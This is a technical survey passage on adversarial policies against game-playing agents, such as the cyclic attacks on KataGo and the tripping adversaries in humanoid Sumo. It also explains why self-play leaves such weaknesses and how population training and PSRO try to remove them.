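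The blinded runner won 99% of games against the adversary, which had usually beaten the sighted one. But blinding also raised the runner's loss rate against the normal opponent from 47% to 78%. The other games showed a similar but less clear pattern.

An ideal reasoner would never expect to do worse by seeing more, because it could ignore whatever didn't help. The runner's network had learned responses to its opponent's posture that helped in normal games but made it fall over against the adversary. The experiment is also evidence against unfamiliarity as the main cause, because the blinded runner coped well with the strange observation of an opponent that seemed never to leave its starting pose.

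If this explanation is right, retraining will remove some harmful responses and leave others for the next adversary to find. The network should also play worse against ordinary opponents if it stops using cues that were sometimes helpful, and the dual-trained runner did become slightly worse against the normal opponent.

But the 99% figure comes from an adversary that had trained against the sighted runner. Gleave and colleagues did not train a new adversary against the blinded runner. A new one might have learned to trip it, as the adversaries trained against the retrained runners did. In StarCraft, Guo and colleagues' reward-gap adversary still won most of its games when the victim couldn't observe it. Manipulated observations therefore explain some attacks well, but a victim that ignored them would still have other weaknesses.

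### More inputs, more openings

Research on image classifiers suggests that networks with more inputs are easier to fool. Gleave and colleagues proposed that game-playing agents are likewise easier to fool when the opponent controls more of their inputs. The opponent's joint positions make up 24 of the victim's inputs in humanoid Sumo and 15 in the ant version, where the adversaries won far less often.

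This is only one comparison, and the two versions differ in more than the number of inputs. For example, a four-legged ant is presumably harder to knock off balance than a humanoid.

*Reducing Exploitability with Population Based Training* provided a more controlled test in 2022, using a game called Simple Push. Two players move around a flat area with two landmarks. One player, the defender, knows which landmark is the real target. The other, the aggressor, gets a higher reward the farther the defender is from the target, and a lower reward the farther away the aggressor is.

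Gleave and colleagues' attack failed in the original version of this game. *Reducing Exploitability with Population Based Training* describes a version in which each player can send its opponent one of 50 meaningless tokens at every step. The tokens have no effect on movement or reward, so a perfect player would ignore them. The attack worked in this version. In a small test that varied the number of tokens, it succeeded with 50 or more and failed with fewer than 25.

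The size of the channel can't be the whole explanation, because both players had it and only the aggressor was easy to exploit. After training for as long as the victim, an adversary playing the defender earned almost twice as much as an ordinary self-play opponent. An adversary playing the aggressor needed about 20 million timesteps, compared with the victim's 25 million, just to match an ordinary opponent. The paper suggests that the aggressor is easier to mislead because it has to watch the defender to work out which landmark is real. The amount of information an opponent controls may therefore matter less than how much the victim depends on it.

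The same paper found adversaries without adding a channel in Laser Tag, a grid game in which players tag each other with beams of light. On average, these adversaries began to outperform their victims in fewer than 15 million timesteps, although some victims were hard to attack. Laser Tag has far fewer inputs than the humanoid games, so agents in smaller games can still be vulnerable.

Board size gives similar but weaker evidence in Go. In 2024, Tseng and colleagues tested their adversaries on smaller boards against victims using 512 visits. The gift adversary and the last adversary from the nine-round loop won with their usual attacks only on boards of 11×11 or larger, and the atari adversary needed at least 15×15. A smaller board has fewer possible games, so a program can come closer to perfect play. But the adversaries had also practised much less on small boards, with only 2.1% of their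 training games on 11×11 boards, compared with 53.6% on 19×19.

### Convolutional networks and transformers

The cyclic attack works against several Go programs besides KataGo. Wang and colleagues' original adversary won 6.1% of its games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo, without training against either. It won those games by capturing rings of stones, and these win rates are high for a player that loses to amateurs.

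All these programs use convolutional networks, so the architecture is an obvious possible cause. Each convolutional layer typically combines information from a point and the eight points around it, so information about the far side of a ring has to pass through many layers to cross the board. A transformer can combine information from distant parts of the board in a single layer.

Tseng and colleagues trained a Go program with a 16-layer transformer from scratch by self-play. They estimated that at 32,768 visits its strength was just below the highest rating any human had reached. At 65,536 visits, it won two of three games against professionals.

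The original adversary, which had never trained against the transformer, won 2.5% of games when the transformer used 512 visits. After further training against the transformer, it won 78% at 65,536 visits. *Vision transformer*, a page on the project's website, describes one of these games. The transformer finished surrounding the adversary's central group on move 248 and captured it soon afterwards, which is normally the right response. The adversary then built another group in the same space, and by move 283 the transformer could no longer save its ring.

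Tseng and colleagues also trained a small convolutional network in much the same way as the transformer. The adversary trained against the transformer often beat this network too, so the weakness it exploited was not unique to transformers. Both networks became more vulnerable to the original adversary as they became stronger at ordinary Go. The convolutional network became vulnerable at a lower playing strength, which suggests that transformers may be slightly more robust.

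The transformer was still highly vulnerable at 13×13, though it should have been less vulnerable on small boards if the problem was that 16 layers were too few to follow a large ring. Tseng and colleagues also built an 11×11 position with a ring in which Black was winning. With 512 visits, the transformer gave White an average 79.9% chance of winning. When they changed one stone to break the ring, the estimate fell to 1.7%, which was correct. With 2,048 visits, its estimate for the original position was correct too. They don't rule out that a much deeper transformer would solve the problem.

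*Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games* (2025) reports better results from ResTNet, a hybrid that alternates convolutional blocks, which are good at local patterns, with transformer blocks. The paper compares a ten-block hybrid with a network of ten convolutional blocks, both trained on a million games between strong human players.

The test used 24 games in which Wang and colleagues' adversary had trapped KataGo. Each network took over from a position where the ring already existed and played 30 games from it against the adversary. The convolutional network lost 70.44% of these games and the hybrid lost 23.91%. The hybrid also predicted more accurately who would own each point at the end, with a mean squared error of 1.07, compared with 2.58 for the convolutional network. An error of 4 would mean being confidently wrong about every point.

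These results show that architecture can greatly affect how well a network judges rings it did not train on. They are weaker evidence of how the hybrid would fare against a determined attacker, because *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games* reports no new adversary trained against it. The old adversary still won almost a quarter of the games. Because both 19×19 networks learned from human games, the experiment also doesn't show whether a hybrid would keep its advantage after self-play.

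### How a network might miscount a ring

In 2023, KataGo's creator, David Wu, proposed a more specific explanation in the comments on the online post *There are probably no superhuman Go AIs*. He suggested that the network learns a way of counting liberties that works for most groups but fails for large rings.

In his account, each layer passes partial counts between neighbouring stones of a group. Let $\ell_i$ be the number of liberties beside stone $i$, and $N(i)$ the stones connected to it. The count that goes from stone $i$ to its neighbour $j$ is then roughly

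$$m_{i \to j} \leftarrow \ell_i + \sum_{k \in N(i),\, k \neq j} m_{k \to i}$$

The network adds the liberties beside stone $i$ to the counts arriving from every direction except $j$. In a row of three stones on an empty part of the board, with 3, 2 and 3 liberties, the middle stone receives a count of 3 from each side and adds its own 2, for a correct total of 8.

In a ring, the counts can return to where they started. Suppose a ring of 20 stones has only 3 liberties left. After 20 steps, a count of 3 has gone all the way round in each direction, so a stone with no liberties of its own receives a total of 6. After 40 steps, the total is 12. A network that counted this way would rate the ring as safe when it was close to capture.

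A correct method would have to track which stones it had already counted. That takes more of the network's capacity, and training on ordinary games does little to encourage it. Wu estimated that large rings whose safety is in doubt occur naturally in less than 0.1% of games. Small rings, such as the stones around a single eye, are common, and the network needs only a few layers to recognise them.

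The best evidence for his account comes from edited positions. In many positions that KataGo misjudged, the error disappeared when someone broke the ring but left the inner group surrounded. It made no difference whether most of the ring's liberties were inside or outside. KataGo's judgement of many ring positions also changed dramatically within two months of the first special training, as one would expect if the network had seen too few examples.

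These observations show that the ring itself causes the error, but they don't show that the network counts liberties in this way. Wu was over 70% confident in the general idea, but acknowledged that he was proposing it "without explicit evidence or confirmation". The transformer results weaken the part of his explanation that depends on convolution, because a transformer doesn't have to pass counts from neighbour to neighbour, although it might still learn to. It remains plausible that both types of network make the error because large rings are rare, since the transformer also learned from its own games.

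Researchers could test this directly by looking for liberty counts in a network's activations and checking whether they are too high for rings. According to a comment in the same discussion, an early group that studied liberty counting made little progress.

In more recent interpretability work on ResTNet, the convolutional network predicted that Black would keep a doomed ring in one position, while the hybrid correctly gave it to White. The paper also maps which points on the board the transformer blocks draw on. One map highlights white stones that are spread across the board and survive to the end of the game, which suggests that the hybrid can combine information about the safety of distant groups. But the paper shows only three such maps for Go, and a map of where a network gets its information doesn't show what it calculates. The liberty-counting hypothesis therefore remains a conjecture.

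### Learning the shape instead of the concept

Hardened Go networks behave as if they had learned a collection of dangerous shapes. Small differences between cyclic attacks, which hardly matter to a human player, could decide whether these networks won or lost. Tseng and colleagues concluded that what the networks learned about one variant did not carry over smoothly to another.

Protection was uneven in cross-tests. The atari adversary usually beat the final victim of the nine-round loop at 512 visits, but it won only 4% of games against KataGo's December 2023 network at 256 visits. The gift adversary, which had beaten the December network, won no games against the undefended KataGo network or the transformer, even when they used only 4 visits.

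Go programs share more weaknesses than adversaries' win rates suggest. An adversary that relies on one program's habitual replies may be unable to set up its trap against another, so a low win rate doesn't prove that the second program understands the trap position. KataGo's developer found that older KataGo networks also misjudged positions from the gift attack. Wu also entered ring positions by hand into Leela Zero, ELF OpenGo and MiniGo, and all three made large errors.

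The networks learned something more general than a list of exact positions, since the loop's victims also improved for a while against a cyclic adversary they had never faced. Another commenter on the post had imagined a network that learns to avoid rings in one corner, then forgets this when the adversary moves to the next corner. Tseng and colleagues' victims, however, lost to new variants without forgetting how to defend against the old ones.

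This account predicts that a defence will fail whenever an adversary can find a variant too different from the training examples. It doesn't explain why the networks generalise so much less than people do. The gift attack involves no ring, so a mistaken idea of rings doesn't explain it either.

Tseng and colleagues suspect that self-play causes the cyclic weakness, because the weakness appeared in both convolutional networks and a transformer trained that way. An agent whose opponent always matches it in strength and reasoning may have little reason to explore, so it could settle on a way of judging groups that almost never fails against that opponent.

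## Why does self-play leave weaknesses?

Self-play leaves weaknesses because an agent that keeps beating its latest version isn't necessarily getting harder to beat. It may cycle through strategies that each lose to the next, or forget how to beat opponents it no longer meets. It may also settle on a strategy that beats every opponent it has met but would lose to one that never comes up in training. Keeping old opponents in the training games helps against cycling and forgetting, but it can't expose the agent to strategies that no past version played, and most of the Go losses seem to come from such strategies.

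### Going round in circles

Self-play works well when an agent that beats the latest version also beats all the earlier ones. *Open-ended Learning in Symmetric Zero-sum Games* (Balduzzi, Garnelo and colleagues, 2019) points out that this holds only in transitive games. Rock, paper, scissors is the simplest game where it fails.

Suppose an agent starts by always playing rock, and in each round retrains until it has the best response to its latest version.

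| Round | Agent always plays | Result against previous version | Loses to | Exploitability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Rock | – | Paper | 1 |
| 2 | Paper | Wins every game | Scissors | 1 |
| 3 | Scissors | Wins every game | Rock | 1 |
| 4 | Rock | Wins every game | Paper | 1 |

Each round of retraining looks like a complete success, but the agent never becomes less exploitable, and after three rounds it is back where it started.

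In *Population-based Evaluation in Repeated Rock-Paper-Scissors as a Benchmark for Multiagent Reinforcement Learning*, Lanctot, Schultz and colleagues (2023) tested these strategies against 43 programs from two old programming contests, in matches of 1,000 throws. Always playing rock or always playing scissors lost all 1,000 points to the opponent that beat it by the most, and always playing paper lost 999. Choosing at random lost only 9, probably mostly by chance.

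Real training changes a policy gradually instead of jumping to a best response, but smaller steps don't solve the problem. Savcı (2026), in *GARIP*, ran gradual self-play on rock, paper, scissors for 5,000 steps. The final pair of policies had a NashConv of 1.999, where the maximum is 2. Near the equilibrium $x^*$, one step of a standard update rule acts roughly like

$$x_{t+1} - x^* \approx \mu e^{i\omega}\,(x_t - x^*)$$

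so the gap to the equilibrium turns through an angle $\omega$ and grows or shrinks by a factor $\mu$. For the standard rule $\mu$ is at least 1, which means that the policy orbits the equilibrium or spirals away from it. The average of all the policies along the way does approach the equilibrium. Developers, however, normally keep only the last network.

### Fictitious play

Fictitious play, which the mathematician George Brown proposed in 1951, makes use of that average. In each round, the agent finds the best response to the mixture of everything it has played so far, then adds that response to the mixture. If the history contains $R$ rounds of rock, $P$ of paper and $S$ of scissors, the total scores against it are

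$$\text{rock: } S - P, \qquad \text{paper: } R - S, \qquad \text{scissors: } P - R$$

The agent again starts with rock. When two responses tie, it picks the one it did not play in the last round.

| Round | Agent adds | History (rock, paper, scissors) | Best response to the history | Exploitability of the history |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Rock | 1, 0, 0 | Paper | 1 |
| 2 | Paper | 1, 1, 0 | Paper | 1/2 |
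| 3 | Paper | 1, 2, 0 | Paper or scissors | 1/3 |
| 4 | Scissors | 1, 2, 1 | Scissors | 1/4 |
| 5 | Scissors | 1, 2, 2 | Scissors | 1/5 |
| 6 | Scissors | 1, 2, 3 | Rock or scissors | 1/6 |
| 7 | Rock | 2, 2, 3 | Rock | 1/7 |

The agent still cycles from rock to paper to scissors, but its history of moves gets closer to an equal mixture. With these tie-breaks, the history's exploitability after $n$ rounds is exactly $1/n$. In Savcı's experiment, fictitious play reached a NashConv of 0.025.

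The mixture of all past strategies becomes harder to exploit, but the newest strategy in any round is still pure rock, paper or scissors and loses every game to the move that beats it. To benefit from the mixture, the agent has to play it, for example by choosing a past version at random before each game or by training a second network to imitate the average of past versions.

Balduzzi and colleagues found evidence that discarding earlier agents is part of the problem. They tested several training methods on Colonel Blotto, a game in which two players secretly divide ten coins among three areas and the larger stake wins each area. The final agent from self-play did worst. But the collection of all the agents produced during self-play did slightly better than one built by responding to the average of past opponents, so useful strategies had emerged during training and then been lost. In a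 second game about allocating resources, though, even the full collection came last.

### Skill and cycles in the same game

Most games lie between a pure contest of skill and rock-paper-scissors. Balduzzi and colleagues proved that any symmetric zero-sum game splits into a transitive part, which depends only on a rating for each agent, and a cyclic part, in which every agent's wins and losses cancel out.

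For $n$ agents, let $A_{ij}$ be agent $i$'s average result against agent $j$, with 1 for a win and −1 for a loss. Each agent's rating $r_i$ is its average result against the whole group, including a zero for playing itself, and the cyclic part $C$ is whatever the ratings leave unexplained:

$$r_i = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j} A_{ij}, \qquad A_{ij} = (r_i - r_j) + C_{ij}$$

Take an invented example with a strong program, an amateur and an adversary, in that order. The program wins 95% of its games against the amateur, the amateur wins 95% against the adversary, and the adversary wins 80% against the program. As average results, those are 0.9, 0.9 and 0.6. The ratings come out at 0.1, 0 and −0.1, and the matrix splits like this:

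$$\begin{pmatrix} 0 & 0.9 & -0.6 \\ -0.9 & 0 & 0.9 \\ 0.6 & -0.9 & 0 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 0.1 & 0.2 \\ -0.1 & 0 & 0.1 \\ -0.2 & -0.1 & 0 \end{pmatrix} + \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 0.8 & -0.8 \\ -0.8 & 0 & 0.8 \\ 0.8 & -0.8 & 0 \end{pmatrix}$$

The last matrix has the same structure as rock, paper, scissors, but with smaller payoffs. The program has the highest rating and the adversary has the lowest, although the adversary usually beats the program.

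Elo ratings, the standard way to rank players in chess and Go, hide the cyclic part because they give each player a single number:

$$P(i \text{ beats } j) = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{-(r_i - r_j)/400}}$$

Here $r_i$ and $r_j$ are Elo points. The player with more points is always the favourite, so no set of Elo ratings can describe three players who beat each other in a loop. If each pair of the three players above played the same number of games, the fitted Elo ratings would place the program about 35 points above the amateur and 70 above the adversary. Those ratings would predict that the program beats the adversary 60% of the time, but the program actually wins 20%.

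The error grows as more ordinary players join the group. With ten identical amateurs instead of one, the ratings in Balduzzi and colleagues' split spread out to 0.7, 0 and −0.7, even though the adversary still wins 80% of its games against the program. If the adversary never joins the group, the ratings don't reflect the weakness at all.

However, a game can have a cyclic part without containing a loop. If A always beats B and C, and B always beats C, the ranking is perfect. But the ratings are ⅔, 0 and −⅔, which leave a remainder of size ⅓ in each match-up because results can't go above 1, however large the difference in skill. Balduzzi and colleagues also allow $A_{ij}$ to be the logarithm of the odds of winning, and with that choice a game that follows Elo exactly has no cyclic part. The subtitle of *On the Limitations of Elo* (2022) makes a related distinction by describing real-world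 games as transitive but not additive.

*Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* (2026) applies the split outside games, to preferences between language models' answers. It also proves that the split is unique for a fixed group of strategies.

### The spinning top

Self-play has produced superhuman players in several games, which would be surprising if cycles were equally common at every level of skill. *Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops* (Czarnecki, Gidel and colleagues, 2020) proposes that the strategies in games people enjoy form the shape of a spinning top, where height represents skill and width represents the amount of cycling at that level. The middle is wide because middling players have many styles that beat one another. The top is narrow because style matters less there and the better player usually wins. The bottom is also narrow because there are few ways of losing to everybody.

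They introduced Nash clustering to measure the width. It first calculates a Nash equilibrium over all the strategies in a sample, and the strategies that the equilibrium uses form the top cluster. It then removes those strategies and repeats the calculation on the rest to get the next cluster, until none remain. A large cluster means that good play at that level requires a mixture of many strategies.

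Czarnecki and colleagues applied this to nine games, including Connect Four, noughts and crosses, and Go on 3×3 and 4×4 boards. For most of the games, they generated about 1,000 players by running standard search programs at different depths and with different random choices, then added some players that tried to lose. All nine games showed the spinning-top shape.

For the ninth game, StarCraft II, Czarnecki and colleagues used 900 agents from the training of DeepMind's AlphaStar. They warn that this result reflects AlphaStar's training more than the game, since each agent had trained to beat earlier ones. The hypothesis also doesn't cover every game. In Colonel Blotto, the clusters kept growing with skill, because the best strategy is to choose randomly among all the arrangements of the coins. A three-card poker game showed a similar pattern, so the narrow top may not exist in games where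 players have to bluff.

In *Measuring the Non-Transitivity in Chess*, Sanjaya, Wang and Yang (2021) drew on more than a billion games between humans on two websites. They grouped players by Elo rating, treated each group as one strategy, measured Nash clusters and counted three-way loops. If $B_{ij}$ is 1 when group $i$ beats group $j$ on average and 0 otherwise, the number of loops through group $i$ is the $i$-th diagonal entry of $B^3$. Both measures peaked between ratings of 1300 and 1700. *JiangJun* (2023) likewise reports the most cycling at middling ratings in human games of xiangqi, or Chinese chess.

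The chess result is weaker than you would expect from the number of games. A rating group averages over thousands of players with different styles, so a loop between groups isn't a loop between styles. Where two groups had no games against each other, Sanjaya and colleagues filled the gap with Elo's prediction, which can't produce a loop by itself. Most players are rated between 1300 and 1700, so that range may have had fewer gaps to fill, which could account for part of the peak.

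The width of the spinning top affects how many past opponents an agent needs to train against. Czarnecki and colleagues simulated training with a population of fixed size, in which each new strategy had to beat the current population on average and then replaced its oldest member. Small populations kept cycling through the same strategies. Above a critical size, nearly all populations reached the best strategies. In the chess data, this took a population of about 50.

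### Do the Go adversaries contradict it?

KataGo plays far above any human but loses to adversaries that amateurs can beat. This creates a large cycle in which KataGo beats amateurs, amateurs beat the adversaries, and the adversaries beat KataGo. "Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops" predicts that such cycles should be small at KataGo's level of skill.

The Go results rule out any useful form of the simplest version of the hypothesis, in which strategies fall into layers and everything in a higher layer beats everything in a lower one. KataGo, the amateur and the adversary would all have to share a layer, which would then stretch from weak club players to superhuman programs. But Czarnecki and colleagues used the layers mainly to build intuition and did not expect real games to divide so neatly. Their theorem about Nash clusters compares whole clusters, each represented by its best mixture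 of strategies, so a single member of a low cluster may still beat a single member of a high one.

Another reply is that KataGo isn't near the peak of the spinning top, which is perfect play. A program that loses to a simple trap is far from it, however easily it beats people. This reply saves the hypothesis but makes it less useful to developers, who can't tell how close their agent is to perfect play until someone has searched for its weaknesses.

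The measurements could also have missed such adversaries because Czarnecki and colleagues sampled general-purpose players, none trained to beat one particular opponent. Their Go boards were also far smaller than those on which Tseng and colleagues' attacks worked.

Czarnecki and colleagues warned that a learning algorithm trained to beat certain opponents may find a very weak strategy that happens to beat them, and that cycles may therefore be a much bigger problem for algorithms than for people. They also proved that full-size Go contains a cycle of at least $2^{1000}$ strategies. In their construction, each player fills its own half of the board in an order that encodes its identity. Once each has read the other's code, the one that is supposed to lose resigns. Nobody would play like this, but the proof shows that weak strategies can form extremely long cycles.

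The hypothesis may well hold for strategies meant to play well in general, but the Go adversaries show that a strong agent can still lose to an opponent that isn't meant to.

### Forgetting

Catastrophic forgetting happens when a neural network loses an old skill while learning a new one. Both skills depend on the same weights, which training adjusts to improve play in the current games. If the old skill is never needed in those games, training doesn't correct the changes that weaken it.

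An agent forgets when it loses a skill it could have kept, as Gleave and colleagues' runner did when it trained only against the adversary. In rock, paper, scissors, an agent that switches from paper to scissors can no longer beat rock, but it hasn't forgotten anything, because no single throw beats both rock and paper.

The usual remedy is to save copies of the agent, called checkpoints, during training and reuse them as opponents. *Game-Guided Skill Discovery through Self-Play for Playable Agent Control* (2026) uses a simple version, inspired by fictitious play. With $K$ checkpoints, the agent meets the latest with probability $p$ and each of the others with probability $(1-p)/(K-1)$. Raising $p$ focuses training on current opponents but reduces variety.

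Choosing evenly from all past versions wastes many games on opponents the agent already beats easily, as *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) points out. Prioritised sampling, which AlphaStar's developers introduced, therefore favours difficult opponents. *FootsiesGym* (2026) applies it to a fighting game. The agent plays 80% of its games against its current self and the rest against stored copies, choosing copy $i$ with a weight of

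$$w_i \propto (1 - \hat{p}_i)^{1/2}$$

where $\hat{p}_i$ is the agent's estimated win rate against that copy. For example, if the agent wins 96%, 75% and 36% of games against three copies, their weights are 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8, and they receive about 3%, 7% and 11% of all games. A copy that the agent always beats receives none, so unless the program retests it occasionally, the agent could forget how to beat it without anyone noticing. *Intercepting an Agile Target with Net-Carrying Drones using Competitive Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes prioritised sampling as a remedy for the same problem in drones that hunt a moving target. It adds that past versions can also be too strong for the agent to learn much from them.

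Developers can also replay data from old games, as KataGo's training does. This takes less computation than playing new games, but unlike a checkpoint, a recorded opponent can't react when the agent changes its play. Some common algorithms, including PPO, are designed to learn from fresh games and can't make much use of old records.

Training against past versions of an agent isn't always worth the time. *Self-Play Reinforcement Learning under Imperfect Information in Big 2* (2026) trained PPO agents for a card game with a limited budget. Agents that played only their current selves won 90.1%, 64.8% and 43.5% of games in three tests, compared with 88.7%, 61.6% and 40.6% for agents that played past checkpoints. The tests measured ordinary playing strength, and the paper suggests that more varied opponents might improve robustness in longer runs. In competitive Pokémon, *VGC-Bench* (2025) could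 not establish which of self-play, fictitious play and a best-response method was strongest, though fictitious play seemed the most reliable.

### Never meeting the winning strategy

A local equilibrium is a pair of policies in which neither player can improve by making a small change, although a large change would help. Training stops there because it changes policies in small steps. Suppose two agents playing rock, paper, scissors have only ever discovered rock and paper. Both will settle on paper, which beats rock and ties with itself. They neither cycle nor forget what they have learned, but they would lose every game to an opponent who plays scissors.

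In rock-paper-scissors, an agent has only three moves to try, so it would soon find that scissors beats paper. In Go, the counter to a strategy may take more than 100 moves and look terrible until the last few. A self-play opponent that tried only the first half of the cyclic attack would lose, so training would discourage it from trying again.

*Reducing Exploitability with Population Based Training* suggests that retraining against an adversary may only move the victim from one local equilibrium to another that is safe against that adversary but still vulnerable to others. This would explain why the retrained runner and KataGo's successive versions all lost to new adversaries.

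Self-play can leave weaknesses even in a transitive game. *DiffFP* (2025) notes that training can stall because it reaches a local minimum or because the network is too limited to represent a better policy. Past checkpoints help little in either case, since they contain only strategies the agent has already played.

### Telling the failures apart

Cycling, forgetting and local equilibria can each produce an agent that beats the latest version of itself but loses to an adversary. Researchers can distinguish these causes by testing the agent against its older versions and against opponents from outside its training.

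| Failure | What happens | Typical sign | What may help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cycling | Each strategy beats the last one but loses to another | Old strategies keep returning, and exploitability doesn't fall | Playing a mixture of past strategies |
| Forgetting | The agent loses a skill it could have kept | It loses to checkpoints it used to beat, and mixed training restores the skill | Checkpoints and replayed data |
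| Local equilibrium | The agent settles before it meets the strategy that beats it | It beats all its past opponents but loses to a newly trained one | Opponents that explore different strategies |

By these signs, the nine-round Go experiment fits a local equilibrium best, since each victim could still beat the earlier adversaries.

In 2026, Savcı looked for cycling in larger games by training neural networks on four board games with several methods. He then froze each agent and trained a new opponent against it. The table shows the percentage of games the new opponent won, averaged over eight runs. Animal Shogi is a small version of Japanese chess. In the last column, training also pulled the agent towards the average of its past policies.

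| Game | Self-play | Fictitious self-play | Past opponents and a pull towards past policies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Connect Four | 79 | 86 | 43 |
| Othello | 94 | 86 | 55 |
| Animal Shogi | 25 | 58 | 43 |
| Hex, 11×11 | 93 | 96 | 92 |

In Animal Shogi, agents trained by ordinary self-play became steadily harder to exploit, and the new opponent's win rate fell from 52% to 28% during training. The win rate barely fell in Connect Four and Othello. Savcı concludes that self-play cycles in those two games but not in Animal Shogi, and that a pull towards past policies helps only in games where self-play cycles.

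A flat curve is consistent with cycling but doesn't prove it. The curve for Hex was just as flat, which Savcı attributes to a learner too weak for the game. Agents stuck in a local equilibrium would also produce one. The poor results of fictitious self-play are less surprising than they look, because the final network is trained as a response to past opponents, and in fictitious play only the average of all the responses is safe.

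A more direct test is to play the checkpoints from one training run against each other and look for loops, in which A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A. *ShuttleArena* (2026), which trains agents to play simulated badminton, found that results among frozen checkpoints depended on playing style and may be non-transitive. It warns that an agent can improve against its current opponents while getting worse against an older style, so no single score can track its progress.

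## Does training against a population of exploiters help?

Training against a population usually makes an agent harder to exploit, but it has not made agents safe from new adversaries. In the best-controlled test, adversaries needed up to about twice as much training to beat agents trained this way, but on average they still succeeded. AlphaStar, DeepMind's program for StarCraft II, used a larger population that included agents trained only to find weaknesses. Those agents clearly improved AlphaStar, yet strong human players still beat it with unusual strategies. How much population training helps depends largely on whether the opponents play differently from one another.

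### A fixed number of opponents

In the simplest design, one main agent, the protagonist, trains against a fixed number of opponents. In *Reducing Exploitability with Population Based Training*, Pavel Czempin and Adam Gleave tried this in 2022 on Laser Tag and Simple Push, the two small games where they had found adversaries for self-play agents. They hoped that with enough opponents, any new adversary would resemble one the protagonist had already faced.

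Training alternates between two steps. The program freezes the protagonist and trains each of $n$ opponents against it, then freezes the opponents and trains the protagonist against all of them. The opponents have the same type of network and the same goal, and differ only in their random starting weights. Each trains for as many timesteps as the protagonist, so training the protagonist and its opponents takes $n + 1$ times as many timesteps as training one agent. Eugene Vinitsky and colleagues had earlier divided a fixed amount of training among the opponents and found little benefit from larger populations. Czempin and Gleave suspected that this division was part of the reason.

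Protagonists trained for 25 million timesteps and were then frozen. The frozen protagonists served as victims for fresh adversaries, which trained against them for up to 50 million timesteps. Each setting had five victims and three adversaries per victim.

The Laser Tag experiments trained agents against populations of 20, 40, 60 and 80 opponents. An adversary counted as successful once its average score rose above zero. This took fewer than 15 million timesteps against self-play agents, and almost twice as long against agents trained with 80 opponents. Larger populations generally helped more, but with diminishing returns. Adversaries that kept training eventually beat the population-trained agents on average.

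The comparison with self-play reversed late in training. The adversaries' average score against self-play agents fell after about 20 million timesteps, and by the end those agents looked more robust than the hardened ones, though the attack may have become unstable. Self-play agents also varied widely in how easy they were to exploit, while the hardened agents gave more consistent results. That consistency is useful to a developer who can't predict whether a self-play run will produce an agent that is easy to exploit.

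In Simple Push, the protagonist played the aggressor, the easier role to exploit. Against fresh adversaries trained for 25 million timesteps to attack it, it did about as well as a self-play aggressor did against its ordinary training opponent. Adversaries that trained for twice as long came out slightly ahead. Training against 2 opponents protected the agent as well as training against 4, 8 or 16. Czempin and Gleave suggest that Simple Push has only a few broad strategies, while Laser Tag allows more variation.

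These results are better evidence than those of most earlier retraining studies because they come from tests against fresh adversaries. But the self-play agents received far less total training, so the experiment can't separate the benefit of varied opponents from that of extra computation. The adversaries also learned in much the same way as the opponents in the population, and the paper acknowledges that a different kind of attack might work better.

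### Do different random seeds give different opponents?

Nothing in this design encourages the opponents to learn different strategies. If one trick is the easiest way to beat the current protagonist, most of them may find it, whatever weights they start with. The protagonist could then gain little more from training against eighty opponents than from training against one.

Lanctot, Zambaldi and colleagues (2017), in *A Unified Game-Theoretic Approach to Multiagent Reinforcement Learning*, measured how much the random seed matters. They trained pairs of agents in several separate runs that differed only in their seeds, then paired agents from different runs. If partners who trained together earn an average total reward of $\bar{D}$ and partners from different runs earn $\bar{O}$, the proportional loss is

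$$R_- = \frac{\bar{D} - \bar{O}}{\bar{D}}$$

In a version of Laser Tag where players lost no points for being tagged, agents on one small map averaged 30.44 with their own training partners and 20.03 with other partners, a loss of 34%. On the largest map, the loss was 72%. The agents had evidently become used to their training partners' habits. In a game about gathering apples, the loss was only 0.3%, presumably because players there rarely need to respond to each other.

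Different seeds can therefore produce quite different policies. But these pairs trained separately. The opponents in a fixed population all train against the same protagonist, so they may be more likely to end up alike.

### Adding one best response at a time

A population can also start small and grow, with each new policy trained to beat a mixture of the existing ones. The standard method is policy-space response oracles (PSRO), which Lanctot and colleagues developed from the double oracle algorithm of 2003. It repeats four steps:

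1. Play the policies against each other and record their average results in a payoff table.
2. Use the table to calculate a meta-strategy, which gives the probability of picking each policy at the start of a game. Double oracle uses a Nash equilibrium of the table.
3. Train a new policy to do as well as possible against an opponent that follows the meta-strategy.
4. Add the new policy to the population, which gives the table another row and column.

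If the two sides have different roles, each has its own population. Policy-space response oracles (PSRO) becomes repeated retraining against the last opponent when the meta-strategy puts all its weight on the latest policy, and fictitious play when it weights all policies equally.

One version of rock, paper, scissors has a fourth option, the well. Rock and scissors fall into the well and lose, while paper covers it and wins. The table gives the row player's result.

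| | Rock | Paper | Scissors | Well |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rock | 0 | −1 | 1 | −1 |
| Paper | 1 | 0 | −1 | 1 |
| Scissors | −1 | 1 | 0 | −1 |
| Well | 1 | −1 | 1 | 0 |

Suppose the population starts with only paper. The best response is scissors, so the program adds it. Scissors beats paper, so the new meta-strategy is to play scissors every time. Rock and well are equally good responses to that.

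If the program adds the strategy well, the population contains a cycle in which paper beats well, well beats scissors and scissors beats paper. The new meta-strategy plays each of the three a third of the time. Rock averages $(-1 + 1 - 1)/3 = -\tfrac{1}{3}$ against this mixture, and the other three strategies average 0. No response averages more than 0, so the program has found an equilibrium of the whole game without adding rock.

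If it adds rock instead, the meta-strategy becomes an equal mixture of rock, paper and scissors. The well move averages $(1 - 1 + 1)/3 = \tfrac{1}{3}$ against that mixture, so the program adds it in the next round. The equilibrium of the full table then gives rock no weight, so the program didn't need to train that policy.

### When PSRO reaches an equilibrium

In a finite two-player zero-sum game, double oracle always reaches an equilibrium if its best responses are exact. Until it does, some strategy can profit against the current meta-strategy. That strategy can't already be in the population, because the meta-strategy is an equilibrium among the population's policies. Each round therefore adds a new strategy until no strategy can profit.

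Policy-Space Response Oracles (PSRO) may have to add every strategy before it reaches an equilibrium, as it does in ordinary rock, paper, scissors. Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026) proved in *Global Policy-Space Response Oracles for Two-Player Zero-Sum Games* that for any meta-strategy rule that uses only the payoff table, there are games where PSRO either has to add every strategy or never reaches an equilibrium.

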